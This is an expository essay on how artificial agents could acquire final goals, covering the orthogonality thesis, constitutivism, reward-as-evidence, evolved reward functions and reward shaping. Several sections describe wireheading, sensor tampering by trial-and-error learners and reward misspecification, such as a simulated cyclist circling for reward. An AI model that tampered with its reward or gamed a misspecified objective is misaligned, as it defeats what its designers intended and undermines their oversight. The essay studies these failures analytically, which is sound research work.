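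Yudkowsky's essay *Created Already In Motion* (2008) argues that a mind needs more than beliefs to draw conclusions or act. He borrows a dialogue by Lewis Carroll in which a tortoise accepts that A and B are true, and that if A and B are true then Z must be, but still won't accept Z. Achilles keeps adding the missing step as a further premise, and the tortoise accepts each one without drawing the conclusion, because its mind has no process that turns premises into conclusions. Yudkowsky makes the same point about action with an invented word, "fuzzle". A mind might believe that pulling a toddler off a railway line is fuzzle, and that a toddler is on the line now, but it won't act unless it has a mechanism that sends whatever it labels "fuzzle" to the system that controls its actions. No further belief can replace that mechanism, not even the belief that installing it would be fuzzle. In *No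 Universally Compelling Arguments*, he concludes that someone who strips every assumption out of a mind, hoping to find a perfectly neutral philosopher, ends up with a rock.

One reader commented under the essay that having to start somewhere doesn't show that anyone has started in the right place. This is correct, because the regress shows only that a first end must come from outside reasoning, not which end it should be. Another reader pointed out that children act on their wants long before they learn words like "good", and then attach those words to what already moves them.

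### Whether any mind can have any goal

If reasoning can't supply ends, a very intelligent mind could presumably have very odd ones. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argues that a mind of any intelligence could in principle have almost any final goal, which he calls the orthogonality thesis. One of his examples is a machine that wants only to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. He allows a few exceptions. A very simple mind may be unable to hold complicated goals, and a mind that badly wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

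Hume's view supports Bostrom's thesis, but the thesis doesn't depend on it. Even if some beliefs motivate by themselves, a stronger standing desire might override them, or a very intelligent agent might never acquire them. The agent might also work so differently from a person that it has nothing much like beliefs and desires. Bostrom avoids relying on Hume by defining intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. Derek Parfit, a British philosopher, had described a man who cares about his future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday, so he would choose agony on a Tuesday over a mild ache on any other day. Parfit thought this irrational, and Bostrom doesn't dispute it, since the man could still be superb at planning.

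Bostrom's definition of intelligence as instrumental skill protects the orthogonality thesis against Kant, but it also limits what the thesis rules out. Müller and Cannon argue that the thesis holds for instrumental intelligence, whereas people who predict a runaway superintelligence assume general intelligence, which might well include thinking about which goals are worth having. Tubert and Tiehen also mean general intelligence. Machines that reconsider their values and machines that never do could both be possible and very capable.

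Stuart Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, defends a narrower version of the thesis, partly by pointing to AIXI, a mathematical ideal of an agent that considers every computable account of its surroundings and chooses the actions that should bring the most reward. No computer could run AIXI, but nothing in its definition restricts what the reward is for. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) objects that separating knowledge from values this cleanly is unrealistic, because the two evolved together in living things, and what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive. This describes animals well, but it doesn't show that engineers must reproduce the connection. AlphaZero is a counterexample within board games, since it became extremely skilled at pursuing a goal that people wrote in a few words.

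### Principles that come with acting

Korsgaard's best defence against the regress is that some standards apply whether or not anyone chooses them. A house has to provide shelter, and a builder who asks why his house should keep out rain has not understood what he is building. Korsgaard thinks action has standards of this kind, so anyone who acts is already subject to them. Philosophers call this position constitutivism. It resembles Yudkowsky's treatment of the tortoise, since in both cases the regress stops at something the mind does rather than at another belief. But Korsgaard thinks every agent has the same starting principles, while Yudkowsky thinks they depend on how the agent was built.

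In "Agency, Shmagency" (2006), David Enoch attacked the idea that an agent must accept certain principles because acting commits her to them. Even if it does, she can reply that she would rather be a "shmagent", something very like an agent but without the commitment. Luca Ferrero answered in 2009 that nobody can make this choice from outside agency, because anybody who asks whether to be an agent is already deliberating. This seems right for human beings, who can't stop deciding things while they are awake. Korsgaard describes people as condemned to choice and action, but this is partly because they get hungry, tired and lonely. A computer program without a goal has no such needs and can sit idle for years without failing at anything.

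Even if the principles are inescapable, they may not say very much.

A mind with no ends gets no direction from the rule that one should take the means to one's ends. Kant's test is for judging proposed policies, and a mind with no inclinations proposes none. Korsgaard's argument about humanity goes furthest, but it derives a person's commitments from the fact that she already values something, so it does not apply to a mind that values nothing. Each principle needs an end, inclination or value that has to come from elsewhere.

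The dispute is then over how far rational principles constrain the material an agent starts with. G. A. Cohen, an Oxford philosopher, challenged Korsgaard with the case of a Mafioso who lives by a code of strength and honour and will kill if the code requires it. The man has an identity and principles, and he reflects on them. Korsgaard accepted that his code gives him real obligations, but answered that he would give it up if he reflected far enough, because it conflicts with the value of humanity, which all his valuing presupposes. Her answer depends on the step from valuing one's own humanity to valuing everybody's, the part of her argument that critics most often reject. The Mafioso can reply that he needs to value only his own life and his family's, and that other people can look after theirs.

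If that step were sound, a few principles could yield many specific ends. In *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), Kant named the happiness of others as an end that everyone has a duty to adopt. What makes other people happy depends on what they want, so an agent that adopted this end would learn the details from the people around it. Rationalism would then have its greatest effect on a machine that already values something and lives among people who value many things.

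### Working towards a value one does not yet have

In the examples so far, the agent either has an end or lacks it. Agnes Callard, a philosopher at the University of Chicago, describes people in between in *Aspiration* (2018). A student enrols in a music appreciation class because she wants to love classical music but doesn't yet. She gets bored during symphonies and promises herself chocolate if she stays awake to the end. If she were there only for an easy grade, the chocolate would be enough to explain her effort. But she sees the chocolate as a stopgap and hopes to need it less and less.

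The regress seems to leave the student with two possibilities. If her new love of music follows from what she already valued, she hasn't gained a new value, and if it doesn't, she had no reason to pursue it. Callard replies that people can grasp a value partly, and that the student acts on a reason she knows she doesn't yet fully appreciate. Callard calls this a proleptic reason because it anticipates a value the student will understand later. The student corrects her aim as she learns to hear more in the music.

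When someone acquires a new taste, part of what changes may be what she can notice. Sara Aronowitz, in *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities*, argues that an agent's values lie partly in how it divides up possible situations, not only in its rewards and its estimates of future reward. Someone new to classical music hears forty minutes of violins. Once she can recognise a theme when it returns in a different key, she has something to look forward to. She might enjoy recognition just as much as before and still have acquired a taste that she could not have had earlier.

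Conditioning of the kind Rigoli reviews could produce part of the same result, since pairing symphonies with chocolate might make symphonies attractive. But unlike a conditioned rat, Callard's student sets up the pairing herself and would count it as a failure if she ended up liking the concert only for the chocolate. Her case is the strongest evidence that thinking can help bring about a new end. It also shows that the process needs something to start from, in her case dissatisfaction with her own taste, some trust in her teacher and the friends who love this music, and a capacity to enjoy patterns in sound. An artificial agent could aspire in this way if its makers gave it some equivalent of these, including the ability to recognise that its present values might be missing something.

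### What a reward signal is a signal of

Reinforcement learning usually treats reward as both what teaches the learner and what the learner ultimately pursues. In *Evidentialism about Reward*, Paul de Font-Reaulx (2026) asks what could play both roles in a person and considers three answers.

Reward might be the innate signal that food, sex or injury sets off. Such a signal is simple enough to train a brain. But if it is also what people pursue, then science and love are only ways of setting it off, and the ideal life would be spent pressing a button that sets it off directly. Most people regard behaviour like that as a disorder. De Font-Reaulx gives the example of compulsive scrolling through bad news, which people can resist when they think about it.

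Perhaps, then, reward is the achievement of one's goals, including learned ones, as in the account that treats goals as set points. This fits someone who wants to prove the Goldbach conjecture (that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes) or wants her children to flourish. But it leads back to the regress. Acquiring a new goal looks like a learning process, and a learning process needs something to aim at, which the goal was supposed to provide. Another objection is that proving a conjecture plays a very different role in the mind from tasting sugar.

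De Font-Reaulx treats the innate signals as evidence about a separate quantity, which he calls basic value, that the mind tries to estimate and pursue. He compares the signals to light falling on the retina. The brain uses the pattern of light to judge how far away a tree is, but its judgment is about the tree, not the light.

A small calculation shows how this would work. Suppose a boy thinks it equally likely that a new food has high or low basic value. Foods of high value taste pleasant 80 percent of the time and foods of low value 20 percent. He tries it and it tastes pleasant. By Bayes' rule, the probability that its value is high goes up to

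$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.8}{0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.2} = 0.8$$

Now suppose he has taken a drug that makes everything taste pleasant. The food is then certain to taste pleasant whichever kind it is, so the calculation gives 0.5 and he learns nothing from the taste. A mind that reasoned like this would have no use for a button that produced reward signals, because it would know where the signals came from. Reasoning could also change its wants directly. In De Font-Reaulx's example, somebody wants a donut, reads that it has 600 calories, and wants it less.

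De Font-Reaulx's proposal gives rationalists an account they need of how reasoning can revise what a person wants without the person first choosing an end. The person always pursues basic value, and reasoning changes only their estimates of how much of it things have. De Font-Reaulx accepts the odd consequence that nothing a person wants is simply an end or simply a means. A mathematician, for example, wants to prove her theorem because she estimates that its basic value is high.

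The view's weak point is its account of basic value. De Font-Reaulx defines basic value by its role, as the quantity that regulates motivation in proportion to its size, and says that the mind can pursue it even if nothing in the world corresponds to it. He imagines a man called Kurt who pursues holiness, and whose behaviour one could explain completely even if holiness didn't exist. But if nothing has to correspond to basic value, it is hard to say what makes a signal misleading, other than a conflict with the mind's own assumptions about how signals relate to value. The mind must have those assumptions before it can learn from the evidence, just as the boy in the calculation above started with the figures of 80 and 20 percent.

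De Font-Reaulx shows that a simple learner, which uses no Bayesian reasoning, can still arrive at the right values if its signal is correct on average. It fails in his example where basic value is healthy eating and the signal is sweetness. There the learner goes on valuing sugar, and more experience only makes it more confident. An empty mind has neither signals nor any idea of what they might be evidence for, so evolution or an engineer would have to provide both.

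### An agent that can edit its own motives

Software might be able to rewrite its own ends, which people can do only slowly and indirectly. Bostrom argues that it usually wouldn't want to. Suppose an agent wants only round pebbles and expects to collect 1,000 of them next year. If it rewrote itself to want shells, it would collect 5,000 shells and 10 pebbles. It has to judge this change by its current end, so it compares 1,000 pebbles with 10 and keeps that end.

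He lists several exceptions. Suppose a quarry owner offers the agent 2,000 pebbles if it becomes the kind of agent that keeps its promises for their own sake, and lets her inspect its code to make sure. The deal is worth taking by the agent's present standard. Afterwards the agent has a second end, and it will keep a promise even when breaking it would bring more pebbles. An agent might also change its ends because other agents care what they are, because it already wants to become a certain kind of agent, such as a compassionate one, or because part of a complicated goal takes up too much memory to be worth keeping.

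Promising is the clearest case of a mind reasoning its way to a new end. An agent that wants pebbles might make a promise to get them, and so adopt keeping the promise as an end in itself. The regress argument doesn't rule this out, because the agent's reasoning starts from its existing desire for pebbles.

Totschnig thinks a machine that develops a general understanding of the world and of itself may well come to change its final goal. He rejects the view, which he attributes to Bostrom and Yudkowsky among others, that an artificial agent can't rationally do so. A commentary, *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making*, explains that in his account the machine uses values to interpret and choose its goals, and that he leans towards the view that these values arise from intelligence itself. It also notes that he doesn't say what these values are in computational terms. Without that,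 his account moves the regress from goals to the values that select them.

Still, better understanding can force an agent to revise an end. In 2011, Peter de Blanc called this problem an ontological crisis. An eighteenth-century chemist, for example, might have built a machine to collect phlogiston, the substance people then thought escaped from burning things. Once the machine learned that burning consumes oxygen and that phlogiston doesn't exist, its goal would no longer refer to anything. It would have to decide what to want instead, and its old goal would guide the decision only loosely.

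An agent is more tempted to edit its reward signal than its ends. Editing the signal is called wireheading, a term that comes from experiments with electrodes. In 1954, James Olds and Peter Milner reported that rats would repeatedly press a lever to stimulate certain parts of their own brains. Yampolskiy (2014) compares wireheading to counterfeiting, which produces money without producing goods, and to students hacking into a school's computer to change their grades.

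Whether an agent tampers with its own reward signal depends on what it wants and how it decides. An agent that wants the signal itself will take an electrode that triggers it as soon as it understands what the electrode does. An agent that wants to collect pebbles will refuse if it plans ahead, because it foresees that it would stop collecting. But an agent that learns by trial and error can come to prefer tampering without foreseeing the result. Suppose a pebble gives a reward of 1 and tampering with the sensor gives 10. With a learning rate of 0.5, one accidental tampering raises the stored value of tampering from 0 to 5, more than the value of any pebble. The essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, which is about learners that adjust their behaviour directly from reward, calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it reliably chooses reward without the task over the task without reward.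 An agent could earn a lot of reward in training and still not be one, for example if it wants to eat pizza and would turn down the reward for pizza it hadn't eaten.

Edward Boyden, a neuroscientist at MIT, thought this kind of temptation might stop machines from improving themselves at all. His essay *The Singularity and the Fixed Point* (MIT Technology Review, 2009) replied to people who expected a "singularity", in which each machine designs a more intelligent one. Boyden pointed out that a repeated process can also settle at a fixed point, a value that the process leaves unchanged. For example, repeatedly halving a number and adding 5 brings any starting number toward 10, and 10 itself stays at 10.

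Boyden saw several ways for an intelligent machine to get stuck. It might work out that the sun will burn out in a few billion years, decide that inventing a better machine is pointless, and play video games instead. It might see so many possible actions that it can't choose among them. Or it might invent entertainment so absorbing that it satisfies its motives without doing anything, as drugs and e-mail do for some people. He concluded that designers have to build in a desire to sustain motivation as intelligence increases.

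Boyden offered no experiments, and his first worry is the weakest. The death of the sun makes an activity pointless only to an agent that wants its work to last. A machine that counts sand has no such wish, and would have good reason to become more intelligent if that let it count faster. The worry about entertainment is more serious because it applies to any agent that learns from a signal it can produce for itself, and greater intelligence makes such an agent better at producing it. Some machines would not need Boyden's remedy, since an agent with one firm, long-term end would protect its own motivation as a means to that end. An agent with many weak ends, or with ends it can satisfy quickly, would need the extra drive he proposed.

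## Reward functions found by simulated evolution

Boyden wanted designers to build in a desire that keeps a machine going, but he did not say how they would find one. Animals' reward functions evolved by natural selection, and a computer can search for reward functions in a similar way, by testing them on simulated agents in worlds unrelated to human prehistory. If that works, an artificial agent can have drives that nobody copied from people. This would count against the strong evolutionary view that the drives must be the ones selection gave to humans, but not against the weaker claim that drives must come from selection of some kind.

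### The best reward for a given learner

In 2009 Singh, Lewis and Barto made the search for a reward function into a well-defined problem, and a year later they extended the work with Jonathan Sorg. Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, define the optimal reward function as

$$r_A^* = \arg\max_{r_A \in \mathcal{R}_A}\; \mathbb{E}_{E \sim P(E)}\; \mathbb{E}_{h \sim \langle A(r_A),\,E\rangle}\big[F(h)\big]$$

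$A$ is the learner, including its learning algorithm and settings, and $\mathcal{R}_A$ is the set of reward functions it could have. Each life takes place in an environment $E$ drawn from the distribution $P(E)$. $\langle A(r_A), E\rangle$ is the learner living in $E$ with reward function $r_A$, $h$ is the complete history of that life, and $F(h)$ is the fitness of that history. The two expectations average over environments and over chance within each life, and the arg max is the reward function with the highest average fitness.

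For each candidate reward function, the computer simulates the agent's whole life in many sampled environments and averages the fitness. The agent learns only from $r_A$, not from $F$. The candidates always include the fitness-based reward function, which rewards the agent directly for fitness. The optimal function therefore scores at least as high as that one, and the experiments measured how much higher it could score.

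### Thirst, boxes and worms

In the first experiment, from 2009, an agent lived for 75,000 steps in a grid of six squares by six, divided by walls into four rooms. One corner held food and another held water, and the corners varied from life to life. Each meal satisfied the agent for one step and added 1 to its fitness. Water added nothing, but a thirsty agent could not eat, and after a drink thirst returned with a probability of 0.1 at each step. Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 reward functions, each consisting of four numbers between −1 and 1. The best one was:

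| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

A hungry agent loses 0.04 more reward per step when it is also thirsty, although thirst does not enter the fitness score. The figures for an agent that has just eaten matter less, because it spends so little time in that state. Every reward function that beat the best fitness-based one penalized thirst. Only a narrow range of penalties helped, and 0.04 worked best. When the reward for not being thirsty was too large, agents drank so much that they didn't eat enough. The search built into the reward function a fact that held in every life, that agents need water to eat, but each agent still had to learn where its own water was.

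The second experiment replaced the food and water with two boxes. A closed box always contained food. When the agent opened one, it stayed half open for one step, during which the agent could eat before the food escaped. Open boxes closed again with a probability of 0.1 at each step. In one condition, food was available throughout a life of 10,000 steps. In the other, life lasted 20,000 steps and the boxes were empty for the first half. Singh and colleagues searched 54,000 reward functions and compared the best of them with the best fitness-based ones.

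| State of the agent and boxes | Food all life: best | Food all life: fitness-based | Food in second half: best | Food in second half: fitness-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fed, both open | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Fed, one open | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Hungry, one half open, one open | 0.2 | −0.005 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, one half open, one closed | 0.1 | −0.005 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, both open | −0.01 | −0.005 | −0.05 | −0.01 |
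| Hungry, one open, one closed | −0.05 | −0.005 | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, both closed | −0.02 | −0.005 | −0.05 | −0.01 |

The best reward functions make a half-open box attractive to a hungry agent, either by rewarding that state or by penalizing it less than every other state. In the second condition, the agent therefore spent 10,000 steps opening empty boxes. By the time food appeared, it had learned how to reach both boxes, so it moved back and forth and ate from each. The agent with a fitness-based reward mostly stayed beside one box, waiting for it to close.

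An observer might compare the first agent with Harlow's monkeys, which kept taking apart a puzzle that contained no food. Opening boxes could not have been a secondary reward for the agent, because nothing in the first half of its life had connected boxes with food. The search had given it an innate drive to open them because doing so led to food later.

The small negative rewards also encourage the agent to explore. Its value estimates start close to zero, so if an ordinary hungry step gives a reward of −0.01, every action it has tried soon looks worse than those it hasn't, and it ends up trying them all. Reward functions that rewarded food and gave exactly zero otherwise didn't encourage exploration this way and did much worse.

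The most striking result came from a third experiment, in 2010. A bird looked for worms in three dead-end corridors on a grid of three squares by three. Whenever it ate a worm, a new one appeared at the end of another corridor, and the bird could not see a worm until it was on the same square. The bird planned its moves with a model built from experience. The model assumed that the present observation contained everything relevant, so it went on predicting worms where the bird had eaten before. The reward was

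$$r = \beta_F\,\phi_F + \beta_c\left(1 - \frac{1}{c}\right)$$

Here $\phi_F$ is 1 when the bird has just eaten and 0 otherwise, and $c$ is the number of steps since it last took the same action in the same place. Repeating an action after two steps earns half of $\beta_c$, and repeating it after fifty earns 98 percent.

| Reward function | $\beta_F$ | $\beta_c$ | Worms eaten in 10,000 steps, on average |
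|---|---|---|---|
| None, so the bird moves at random | 0 | 0 | 60.5 |
| Fitness-based | 1 | 0 | 1.1 |
| Best found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.7 |

A bird that wanted only worms got about one in its whole life, because it kept acting on its mistaken model. The successful bird mainly wanted to do things it had not done lately, and cared just enough about worms to eat them when it found them.

### Why a limited learner needs other rewards

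Events that count towards fitness are often rare, so a learner rewarded only for them has little to learn from, and the agents with the boxes did not live long enough to overcome this. A longer life would not have helped the bird, because its model could not represent where the next worm might be. Its preference for neglected actions compensated for a false belief that it couldn't correct.

Singh and colleagues accept that a simple fitness-based reward would eventually lead a learner to the best behaviour if it had a correct model and unlimited time in an unchanging world. They quote the economists Larry Samuelson and Jeroen Swinkels, who make a similar argument about people. If people fully understood how the world works, a desire for as many descendants as possible would serve their genes better than separate desires for food and sex. Since people don't, selection does better by making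 food and sex rewarding in themselves.

On this account, the best reward function depends on the learner's weaknesses as well as its environment. A machine that learned much better than people might need fewer drives, which fits Byrnes's guess that curiosity matters mainly early on. But no machine could have a complete model of the real world, so some weaknesses would remain, and they would differ from a human's. There is little reason to expect the best reward function for a machine with a huge memory and no childhood to resemble the human one.

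Engineers had long used reward bonuses to speed up learning. In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell showed how to add them without changing which behaviour is best. The effect of such a bonus disappears with enough learning, so a bonus of this kind could not have kept the bird searching all its life. The evolved reward functions, by contrast, change what the agent is trying to do.

Trying every candidate works only when there are few of them. In *Evolved Intrinsic Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, Niekum (2010) instead used genetic programming, which repeatedly keeps and alters the better programs in a set of small computer programs. In the world of food and water, the evolved programs beat the best function from the exhaustive search, partly because they were not restricted to a fixed list of values. Adding two or four random variables irrelevant to the task slowed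 the search only slightly. So a search can find which features of a situation to ignore, at least in a world of 36 squares.

### Creatures that inherit their goals

Researchers were already evolving goals in the early 1990s. Ackley and Littman (1992), in *Interactions Between Learning and Evolution*, asked whether simulated creatures could learn with natural selection as the only feedback. The creatures lived among plants, carnivores, walls and trees that gave shelter. Each inherited two small neural networks. The evaluation network turned what the creature sensed into a single number for how good its situation was, and it stayed the same for life. The action network chose moves and changed with experience. If the evaluation rose after a move, the creature became more likely to repeat it in similar circumstances, and if the evaluation fell, less likely.

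Ackley and Littman did not program their simulated creatures to value plants. A creature whose evaluation network happened to favour plants would learn to approach them, live longer and leave more offspring. They found that learning and evolution together produced populations that survived to the end of the simulation more often than either did alone.

The original study did not report statistical tests or enough detail for others to repeat the work. In *Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning*, Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo (2026) rebuilt the world and ran 4,000 trials for each kind of creature, each lasting at most 2,000 steps. They also tested creatures controlled by a short list of if-then rules instead of neural networks. The table gives the average time before a whole population died out.

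| Kind of creature | Neural networks | If-then rules |
|---|---|---|
| Learning and evolution | 1,075.5 | 1,277.1 |
| Learning only | 1,014.6 | 1,149.1 |
| Evolution only | 836.9 | 1,013.0 |
| Neither, with fixed random networks | 905.4 | not tested |
| Random walk | 863.8 | not tested |

The old result holds up, since combining evolution with learning comes first in both columns. But among neural creatures, inheritance added only about 61 steps, or 6 percent, to learning alone, while replacing their networks with rules added 202. The learning-only creatures inherited nothing, so selection had not shaped their goals, yet they outlived creatures that didn't learn. Evolution by itself did worse than moving at random with neural networks, but better with if-then rules. These results may reflect the time limit more than the effect of inherited goals, because selection has little time to act in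 2,000 steps, whereas Ackley and Littman followed one of their populations for more than 3 million.

In that longer run, behaviour that creatures had once needed to learn, such as approaching plants, gradually became instinctive, which is known as the Baldwin effect. Ackley and Littman also described an effect they called shielding. If creatures are born with an action network that keeps them away from carnivores, a mutation that makes the evaluation network rate carnivores as good does little harm, because the creatures seldom get close enough to learn from it. Such mutations can accumulate until the population has goals that would kill it if its instincts failed. In *Modeling the Evolution of Motivation*, Batali and Grundy (1996) argued more generally that an animal's way of evaluating its actions has to evolve along with those actions.

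### From grid worlds to video games

DeepMind applied the same idea to Quake III Arena, a three-dimensional game in which two teams try to capture each other's flags. In work published in *Science* in 2019, Max Jaderberg and colleagues trained a population of 30 agents. Winning was too rare a signal to learn from, so each agent had its own internal reward, a set of weights on events such as capturing a flag. In the inner loop, each agent learned to collect that reward. The outer loop used only match results to replace weaker agents with copies of stronger ones, altering the copies' internal rewards and settings such as the learning rate. The resulting agents won more often than strong human players.

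If selection acts only on individual success, it is unlikely to produce a drive to help others, because helping puts the helper at a disadvantage. *Evolving intrinsic motivations for altruistic behavior* (2018) applied selection to groups as well as individuals, which is how some biologists explain altruism in animals. The agents played games in which everyone does better if all do their share of the work, but each player gains by leaving it to the others. Under selection at both levels, agents could evolve rewards that made them cooperate. A designer who wants such drives therefore has to set up the competition to favor them.

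In 2020, Zeyu Zheng, Singh and colleagues used calculus instead of mutation to improve reward functions. Their method calculates how a small change in the reward function would alter what the agent learns, and how that would affect its score. Suppose that raising the reward for exploring by 1 shifts one of the agent's settings by 0.1 during learning, and that each unit of that setting adds 3 to the final score. The change would then add about 0.3 to the score, so the outer loop raises the reward a little and calculates again. Over many lifetimes in small simulated worlds, the learned reward functions came to encode when to explore and when to exploit what the agent had found. They also worked for other kinds of learner, and when the experimenters changed the effects of the agents' actions. A copied policy would have been less useful in these cases because it specifies how to act rather than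 what to aim for.

Sorg's 2010 method had already used gradients to adjust a reward function while the agent was learning. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) groups this method with evolutionary search, since in both an outer process adjusts the reward that an inner process learns from. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) derives a rule for updating the reward in this way that works with any reinforcement learner.

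*Evolution of Fear and Social Rewards in Prey-Predator Relationship* (2025) simulates evolution without a separate fitness score. Its prey and predators inherit weights that set how rewarding they find food, their own actions and what their sensors pick up, but they learn their behaviour from scratch in each life. An agent dies when its energy runs out, or at random with a probability that depends on its age and energy. Reward weights spread if the agents that carry them reproduce.

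*Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors* (2025) proposes using the survival of genes as the reward. At each step, an agent would receive, for every related genotype alive, a reward equal to the share of genes the two have in common, so a relative with 8 of its 10 genes would add 0.8. Another version adds reward for births and subtracts it for deaths, with the same weighting. The agents would have to learn how best to keep their genes alive, which the grid-world results suggest will be difficult. The reward arrives at every step, unlike the bird's worms, but an agent will struggle to tell which of its own actions increased the number of living relatives.

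The newest searches cover far more possible rewards. *Habitats* (2026), from November, evolves reward functions written as Python programs. Each new program trains a new agent from scratch, while surviving programs keep the agents they have already trained. A program can remember earlier events in an episode, so it could reward an agent only the first time it opens a door. This research has not yet produced a general-purpose drive. According to *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a research agenda from September, the existing candidates fail in characteristic ways, though some might compensate for one another's failures. It suggests giving artificial worlds some of the constraints that living things face, such as limited energy.

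### A slow test behind a fast learner

An internal reward can be wrong. The capture-the-flag agents could have earned points while losing matches, and the agent in the previous section learned to tamper with its own sensor. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen argues in *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* that a fast learner with an imperfect reward needs to be checked by a slower, cruder test that it can't cheat.

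He begins with a business that gets no feedback except whether it goes bankrupt. Its managers make millions of decisions and receive one bit of information about all of them, so they can't tell which decisions were at fault. Across enough businesses, bad decisions will still tend to be more common among the failures, but learning this way is extremely slow and wasteful. A manager who watches daily sales learns much faster. But sales can mislead, for example if the business is selling at a loss, and getting better at raising sales won't reveal the mistake.

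The two kinds of feedback therefore work best together. Firms learn mostly from their daily figures, and bankruptcy eventually removes those whose figures were misleading. In the DeepMind experiment, points served as the daily figures and the match result served as bankruptcy. Animals adjust their behavior quickly using learned values, and death slowly removes those whose values mislead them.

Gwern thinks pain plays a similar role inside a single life. People born unable to feel pain injure themselves repeatedly and often die young. Paul Brand, a surgeon who treated leprosy, tried to make gloves and socks that would warn patients who had lost feeling in their hands and feet. The patients ignored the warnings when stopping was inconvenient. When Brand's team added electric shocks, some patients switched the device off, did the dangerous thing and switched it on again. A warning protects the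 body only if it hurts and the person can't turn it off. People can still act against pain for a good enough reason, such as a vaccination. If the reason turns out to be mistaken, the pain persists and they eventually change their minds.

This is a good argument against letting an agent edit its own drives freely, which rationalists might otherwise welcome. But it holds only if the survivors copy themselves accurately, because selection can't improve things otherwise. Gwern stresses this condition in the case of companies, which can't meet it, and he makes the same objection to cultural evolution. Cultures seldom die out and their practices change quickly, so he doubts that selection among them has stored much useful knowledge. That weakens Hayek's explanation of why traditions work, but not the evidence that people adopt them.

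Software can be copied perfectly, so an outer test could work better for machines than for firms. But the test also has to measure the right thing. A match can be scored by who wins, but nobody has a comparable score for whether an agent in the wider world is pursuing good ends.

### Whether anyone would build a mind this way

Even if evolution can find motives, engineers may not use it. In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (2021), Byrnes argued that people will write the learning algorithm of a future general intelligence themselves. He compares the human genome to a program's source code and a person's life to running that program, with programmers doing the job evolution did.

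He points out that engineers who wanted to fly studied wings and aerodynamics rather than breeding generations of flying machines. He says automated search is a good way to design something that takes little computing to run and is too complicated for people to write, such as the part of an image classifier that recognises trucks. Learning algorithms, by contrast, take a great deal of computing to run but rest on a few simple principles.

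The time each trial takes matters most. Testing whether a candidate algorithm can learn to understand the world requires letting it learn, which Byrnes expects to take at least weeks and possibly more than a year. If each trial took a month and ended in success or failure, ten years of trials run one after another would yield at most 120 bits of information. Engineers would do better to look at each result, work out what went wrong and change the code. Running many copies at once would speed up the search but cost more. Byrnes adds that an algorithm found by blind search would probably run slowly. For example, a search that could build only with matrix multiplication might find a way to sort a list, but it would be far less efficient than a sorting program written for the purpose.

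Byrnes also claimed that people had invented every well-known learning algorithm, which is no longer quite true. In October 2025, a Google DeepMind team that included Singh and Silver reported in *Nature* that an automated search had discovered a reinforcement learning rule that outperformed human-designed rules on a standard set of Atari games. People still designed the search and the form the rule could take. The result lies somewhere between the searches Byrnes had always expected, which adjust settings within a human design, and the full evolution he thought unlikely.

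Byrnes's argument is mainly about learning, and it allows for the experiments described here. Singh and colleagues wrote the learner and searched over at most seven numbers, and the search in capture the flag adjusted the rewards and settings of a learner that people had written. Byrnes expects programmers to write the reward function of a general intelligence by starting with whatever is easy and obvious and improving it by trial and error. That would also be a search, with people as its outer loop. It would select for what the programmers can see and want, perhaps after very few trials.

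### What the experimenters supplied

In all of these experiments, people chose the environments, the range of possible rewards, and either a fitness measure or the rules of birth and death that replaced it. Hamidi and Deacon prefer algorithms that drop the fitness measure and keep any candidate that meets a minimal criterion, such as surviving long enough to reproduce, but a person still has to choose that criterion.

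These choices determined much of the result. Singh and colleagues let the reward depend on the state of the boxes so that it could encourage play. They set the probability of a box closing so that running between two boxes would usually work better than waiting at one. They included a reward term for neglected actions because they expected persistent exploration to help the bird. The search discovered that this term should have a weight of 0.989, but the idea of rewarding curiosity came from the researchers. Niekum's programs and those of *Habitats* can surprise researchers much more, though people still supplied the world and the standard of success for each search.

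In the early 1990s, the biologist Thomas Ray came closer to evolving programs without a preset standard of fitness. His simulation, Tierra, filled a computer's memory with short programs that copied themselves with occasional errors and competed for space and processing time. Ray set no goal, and parasites evolved that used other programs' code to reproduce. But he had written the first program and the simulation's rules, and the programs had no reward signal and learned nothing during their lives. Tierra is evidence that selection can work without a fitness score, but not that it can produce motivation.

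## Reward functions written by people and by language models

Engineers write most reward functions themselves, rather than taking them from genes or searching through thousands of candidates. If they could write down exactly what a machine should want, it would not need to inherit motives. But they have had trouble doing this even for tasks as simple as riding a bicycle.

### The bicycle that rode in circles

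A reward that matches a task exactly usually comes too rarely for an agent to learn from, as winning did in capture the flag. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) describes how experts instead use a more frequent reward and adjust it by trial and error until the agent learns. Engineers call this kind of guidance reward shaping.

In 1998, Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away. According to Klassen's (2016) lecture slides on reward shaping, it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. It earned reward on about half of each lap, while heading towards the goal, and lost none on the other half. The learning algorithm had worked properly, because circling forever brought more reward than arriving. This is reward misspecification,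 in which a reward function rewards something other than what its designer wanted.

The bonuses that Ng, Harada and Russell proposed in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999) avoid this trap. The designer gives every situation $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential. Whenever the agent moves from $s$ to $s'$, it receives a bonus on top of its ordinary reward:

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

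Whatever potentials the designer chooses, the best policy with the bonus is also the best policy without it.

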